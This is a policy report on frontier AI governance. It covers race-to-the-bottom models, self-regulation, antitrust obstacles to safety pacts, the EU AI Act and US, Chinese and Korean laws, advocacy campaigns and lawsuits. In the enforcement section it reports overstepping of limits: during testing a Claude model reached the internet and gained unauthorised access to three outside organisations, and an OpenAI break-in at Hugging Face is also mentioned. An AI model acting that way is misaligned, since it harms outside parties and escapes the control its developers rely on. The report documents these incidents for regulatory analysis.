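*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a very powerful AI takes the whole prize. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

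Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

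When μ and the teams' hostility to each other (*e*) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level (*s*) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), neither cuts safety at all. Surprisingly, the chance of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1 rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, or everyone's.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams choose only once, with no inspector, no penalty and no chance to respond to each other. The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it is not an argument against inspecting their precautions.

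*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other by speeding up or pausing at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm may pause out of self-interest alone until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Information about each other's progress helps firms avoid a race, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

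In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the developers just behind the leader may be the ones to worry about.

### How frontier AI compares

The small number of frontier AI firms should help self-regulation. A handful of companies can monitor each other more easily than the 160 or so in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, and each has enough at stake to care about the outcome. But a single holdout can still undo the arrangement, and several of the firms that might hold out are Chinese.

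AI development is much harder to observe than the chemical industry, where the law made every sizeable plant report its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers keep their strongest models in-house for months, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes restraint hard to sustain.

Outside inspection has begun, with the four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026. It would be harder to copy INPO's practice of using inspectors from other companies. Regulation shielded nuclear utilities from much competition, so an engineer from another plant posed little commercial threat. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI's training methods would learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

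Self-regulation in AI mostly lacks sanctions. AI companies have no equivalent of INPO's link to insurance, and nothing obliges Google to pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes. They share a reputation to some extent, since a bad enough accident at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the industry as a whole often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. That gives companies a reason to set up a common programme, but the programme won't necessarily be good, because a trade association can protect the industry's reputation by changing what people think without changing what its members do.

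### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to agree on safety limits, and harder still to punish a company that breaks them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to release better products later than they otherwise would looks a lot like such an agreement, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competition would endanger public safety.

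On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Within nine hours, the four biggest American laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

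Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies for triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, contains no leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Whatever the courts decide, the companies' lawyers will probably advise them to say less publicly.

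Large AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because outsiders can have trouble telling a safety pact from a cartel, and established companies could profit from either.

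Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents AI companies from coordinating on safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing legal routes allow more coordination than the debate over a waiver suggests. The government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors date from 2000, and the agencies are only now revising them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Sharing information about a security flaw probably carries fairly little legal risk, but jointly delaying a product is much riskier. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

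That leaves the threat of law, which King considers central. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often on third parties to check compliance. The threat is weak in Washington for now. President Trump rejected the companies' September calls for regulation, although some American states and the EU have already passed laws.

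### The best case for self-regulation

The main attraction of self-regulation is speed. OpenAI paused a major training run within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, and few legislatures could have acted as fast. Companies can revise their own rules as quickly as the technology changes. Developers also know their systems better than any official does, and INPO's inspectors earned respect largely because they had run plants themselves.

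Speed and expertise are advantages of self-regulation, but neither gives a company a reason to act when acting is expensive. Governments can also hire or borrow experts, though they will struggle to match industry salaries. Adaptability helps whoever writes the rules, and AI companies have used it both to cover new dangers and to loosen their promises to pause. The chemical industry did improve Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with mandatory outside checks, but this came after years of criticism and a published study showing that members did no better than non-members.

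Self-regulation also lets companies try out tests and thresholds, and lawmakers can later make the useful ones compulsory, as California has done by requiring frontier safety frameworks. This is probably the strongest argument for self-regulation, because it treats voluntary rules as a first draft of the law. But lawmakers who copy these rules can also copy their shortcomings, such as the frameworks' focus on the decision to release a model.

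## Which laws now bind AI developers?

Several of frontier developers' voluntary promises are now legal duties. The EU, California and South Korea require the largest developers to manage or report on the dangers of their most capable models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though mainly to control content. Most of these laws are better at making companies disclose risks than at making them halt risky development.

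### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. Its best-known parts regulate uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, they ban nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and put strict requirements on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter, the one that matters most to frontier developers, covers general-purpose models regardless of their use.

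The chapter binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

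The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for reasons such as its abilities or number of users. This discretion partly answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of capability.

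Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

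The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must show that they meet their legal duties, either by following the code or in another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, only for models with systemic risk, safety and security.

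The safety chapter is similar to a frontier safety framework, but a regulator oversees it. A signatory must define levels of risk, send the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models) a report on each model, and usually bring in independent evaluators. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by a model within two. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it sets itself.

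The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, so the main effect of its refusal is that it lacks a convenient way to prove compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

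The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can now also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026)). For a company with many European customers, that could be worse than the fine.

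The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed parts of the AI Act but not the duties on general-purpose models. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and widened the AI Office's supervision to cover some of the products that developers build on their own models.

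On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for failing to answer.

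The first hard case concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a similar episode at Anthropic, where a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

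By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not fined any developer under these rules.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption applies. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Commission's guidelines lend this view some support, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But guidelines can't override the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately have to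 decide. If the lawyers' reading prevails, developers will be able to do some of their most dangerous work without any duty under the Act to make it safe.

The AI Office is also small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, described in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Uuk, several advocacy groups told EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to check. The Commission can hire outside experts and consult a panel of 60 scientists, but a few dozen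 officials will still struggle to check the work of companies with thousands of engineers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

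A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

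SB 53 goes further than the EU's Act in one respect, because it explicitly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, which can arise before a model is sold. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess these risks, but the public doesn't see the summaries.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model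 that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, the bill's clearest requirement to hold back a model, before the law took effect.

### Federal preemption and a proposed ban

Congress could still preempt these state laws by passing a national law that displaces them. President Trump and many in the industry want a single national policy instead of fifty different ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with laws identified as burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override many state AI laws.

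An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress must pass a statute that displaces it, or a court must strike it down. Congress does not appear to have passed such a statute by early December 2026, so SB 53 still binds developers and New York's law is still due to take effect in January. Broad preemption also looks less likely now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Preemption would not necessarily weaken regulation, since Congress could replace the state laws with something stricter. Critics usually object to displacing state rules without enacting comparable national ones.

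Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Congress has not passed the bill, which would go much further than any law now in force. It would outlaw superintelligence (broadly, AI that far exceeds human abilities) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

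### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that the public can't use. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, further rules have required providers to label AI-generated content.

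This is closer to licensing than anything in American law, because a company without approval can't launch. But the assessment is mainly about content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and block material the state considers subversive, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model that is very good at hacking but avoids forbidden political topics might pass easily. China's official guidance does discuss loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is soft law.

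South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product or service uses generative AI. They have extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must have a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

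### Duties to disclose and duties to stop

The table sets out the rules that matter most to developers of general-purpose models.

| Law | Who is bound | What they must do | Power to stop a model | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ calculations | Document models and summarise training data; with systemic risk, also test, reduce risks and report incidents | Yes, on the EU market | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
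| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on models and incidents | No | Attorney general, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, with the same thresholds as California | Much the same as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | No | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
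| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Control content; many must also pass an assessment and register | Yes, before launch or afterwards | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Set by other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI companies serving the Korean market, with safety duties from 10²⁶ | Label AI output; above the threshold, manage risks and report | Ministry can order a company to end a breach | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |

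A duty to disclose requires a company to tell the public or a regulator what it has done, while a duty to stop prohibits it from going ahead under certain conditions. The EU's bans on nine practices are duties to stop, but they cover uses such as social scoring and do not limit how powerful a model can be. For frontier models, the EU leaves the first decision to the developer, and the Commission can intervene if it thinks that decision was wrong. None of the five laws bans developers outright from creating a particular capability.

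California's SB 53 works more indirectly, by penalising a large developer for breaking its own framework. A written promise to pause is therefore enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. But the developer can remove the promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may also discourage strong promises, since a developer that never promised to pause can't be penalised for breaking that promise. This probably helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal compliance.

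Disclosure is still of some use because it gives investors, journalists and courts statements to hold a company to, and a false statement can now lead to a fine. It also creates a record that lawmakers can use when they write stricter rules.

The penalties vary widely. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, a single Californian fine won't deter a company that cares only about profit, even if the state is certain to catch it. The European fine would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 8%. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so even a small fine can have some deterrent effect.

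### Can one market's rules stand in for a treaty?

Some people hope that national laws will make a treaty less necessary. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies often adopt the EU's rules worldwide even though nobody outside Europe requires it. This happens when the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is capable and strict, the regulated activity can't easily move elsewhere, and making separate versions of a product costs more than making one that meets the strictest rule.

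Frontier AI partly meets the last condition. Suppose it costs $10 million to test a new model to the EU's standard. Once the developer has paid that, it can sell the tested model in Brazil or Japan without paying for more tests. Rules about how a company trains, tests and secures a model should therefore spread fairly easily. Rules that apply to each user or sale should spread less easily, because a developer can label images or check users' ages in one country only, and can release a model in Europe three months later than in America. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise predicted that only parts of the EU's regime would spread.

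The evidence from data protection is mixed. When the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe off contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so that the GDPR no longer covered them.

American AI developers have signed the EU's code and publish safety documents that anyone in the world can read. This is weak evidence of the EU's influence, because several of them had frameworks before any law required one. Companies can instead respond to strict rules by offering less in that market. Meta refused to sign the code and also declined to license some of its Llama models that handle images to companies and individuals based in the EU.

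Laws can also spread when other legislatures copy them. New York's amendments follow California's text closely, and South Korea borrowed the EU's idea of regulating AI according to risk. Copying makes it cheaper for companies to comply and could make a later treaty easier to agree on, because governments would start from similar rules. Copying can also lower standards, as it did when New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

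Controlling market access gives a regulator little power over models that companies don't sell. A developer can use its strongest model internally for months to write code, do research or train a successor, and the EU has the least leverage during that time. California's rules on internal use help, but they depend on the developer's own assessments and don't block any use. As companies rely more on unreleased models, laws that take effect when a model is sold will cover less of the danger.

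Companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities, as the Council of the EU has acknowledged. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't shut down a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, and it would have trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no business or assets in Europe. If such a developer publishes its model's weights, Europeans can still download them. The United States and China could regulate their own developers directly, but each has reason to worry about what the other will do. The US government can also retaliate against strict European rules, and Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

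National and regional laws can therefore achieve part of what a treaty would. They can probably get most commercial developers to test and document the models they sell, since few would want to lose a market as large as the EU. They can't assure one government that a rival's companies aren't free riding. They also don't cover much of what governments do with AI. The EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, and South Korea's law exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

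## What have campaigners and company lobbyists achieved?

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill that campaigners sponsored and most of the big AI companies opposed. Campaigners and companies have both tried to shape other AI laws through advocacy (organised efforts to change policy). Campaigners have persuaded legislators to take up binding limits on frontier AI, and in Britain they wrote a bill, but no legislature has passed the bans they want. Companies have weakened several laws through lobbying, which is advocacy by or for companies, but they have also lost some expensive fights.

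### How advocacy can change a rule

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) describe how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads between states. During *emergence*, campaigners try to persuade governments roughly one at a time. If enough governments accept the norm, a *cascade* begins, and others follow largely because they care about their reputation. During *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm and officials apply it out of habit, as they now do with women's right to vote.

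Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, or roughly 64 of the United Nations' 193 members today. Some states matter more because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For anti-personnel landmines, these were the countries that produced the mines, and for frontier AI they are the United States and China. A norm against building superintelligence is still at the first stage.

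*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a group that its own government ignores can pass information to allies abroad, who get their governments to apply pressure. These cross-border networks did best when the issue was bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of causes led to someone responsible. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself fits that description well, but human extinction caused by a future AI system doesn't, because the chain is long and experts dispute most of the links.

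Keck and Sikkink also distinguish five levels of influence. Campaigners may get an issue onto the agenda, change what governments say, change procedures, change policy or, hardest of all, change behaviour. A parliamentary debate, even one with a large audience, belongs to the first level.

Shocking events can speed up lawmaking by creating what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when a problem has wide attention, the political mood is favourable and somebody has a solution ready. Campaigners can rarely create these windows, but they can prepare a draft law in advance.

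This makes it hard to tell whether a campaign caused a rule, since the shock alone might have been enough. The best evidence is a document linking the two, such as a bill that uses the campaign's wording or an official's record of acting on its request. Without such a document, the timing should at least fit the campaign better than the rival explanations, and similar places without a campaign should have changed less. Claims about the effects of lobbying should meet the same standards, although much lobbying happens in private and leaves fewer documents.

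### Open letters and protests

The table lists the main public statements. The results column includes only effects with some visible link to the statement.

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 | Members of the European Parliament cited it when they called for a global summit |
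| Statement on AI risk (May 2023) | Make reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority" | Hundreds of experts and executives | British campaigners built a statement for lawmakers on it |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | An international agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | No agreement by early December 2026 |
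| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 800 at launch, and later over 100,000 | Bills in 2026 with a similar aim, but no proven link |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. No laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, launched xAI four months later. But in April 2023 about a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models.

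The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the May statement, which did not propose any particular rule. About a week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first AI safety summit. Sunak had also been meeting those executives, so the public statements were only part of the reason for the summit.

The two statements of 2025 had more specific demands. The Red Lines organisers launched theirs during the United Nations General Assembly and suggested limits such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such a mix makes the demand harder to dismiss as partisan, but the signatories would probably disagree about almost every detail of a law.

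PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, relies more on street protest. It wants a treaty to halt training of the most powerful models. Its members demonstrated in 13 countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, mostly in small groups. In June 2025 several dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report. Google had already published a report by then, so the protest can't have prompted it. But 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint, which is a reasonable result for a small volunteer group.

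### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI is a non-profit that works mainly by briefing legislators in person. It began cold-calling British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three people doing the work. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Slightly under half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after meeting its staff. The assessment is not independent, because its authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

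ControlAI's campaign was judged to be among the fastest in a comparison with eight others in Britain, but that depends on who is counted. Its 125 supporters include 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about 46 members of the House of Lords, so only about 47 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about twelve months, though unlike ControlAI it started with wealthy backers and a cause that voters already knew.

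The statement was also fairly easy to sign. It called superintelligence a threat to national security, but asked only that the government keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group used the statement to build a coalition and then turned the conversation towards a ban.

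The later steps are the best documented of any campaign for AI rules. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input. The amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs from three parties, would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

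Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, and a backbench MP's bill very rarely becomes law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on national security. This goes somewhat further than the government's position in February, when a minister told the Lords only that it would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *AI Superintelligence Debate*).

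ControlAI therefore deserves credit for the bill's text, much of the coalition behind it and probably two debates in the Lords, but it has not yet changed British law.

Companies have much better access to ministers than campaigners do. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters, against about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside industry had 28 combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a meeting doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, a campaign that recruits backbenchers is trying to influence a government that hears mostly from industry.

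### Resignations

On 8 September 2026, the day Sobel introduced the bill, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had 104 million views within a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

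A resignation can persuade people where a petition would not, because a researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory gives up a very large salary and so is probably sincere, while signing a petition requires no sacrifice. Hubinger's reply may have mattered more, since companies usually dismiss critics who have left as disgruntled. But a sincere warning can still be wrong, and colleagues who stay because they think the risk is acceptable rarely attract much attention. Resigning also hurts the cause, because the laboratory loses someone who might have argued for caution.

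Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The timing suggests staff pressure played some part, but no public document confirms this. Amodei also had other reasons to act that month, including the incidents at both companies.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

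No American statute bans frontier AI development, so the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts issue orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

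Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted that argument from a doctors' association in a 2023 case. Even if the non-profits meet the requirement, a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry under a general business law while Congress and the state legislature are considering laws specific to AI.

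The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can hardly call a risk imaginary after disclosing it to investors, but admitting that a product could be dangerous doesn't establish that making it is illegal.

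No court had ruled by 13 November. A suit like this can achieve something even if it fails, since judges may order companies to hand over internal documents. It could also do harm, because executives will say less about risk if the companies' lawyers conclude that candour creates liability.

### Support in polls and weight at the ballot box

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% favoured rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement on Superintelligence, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it.

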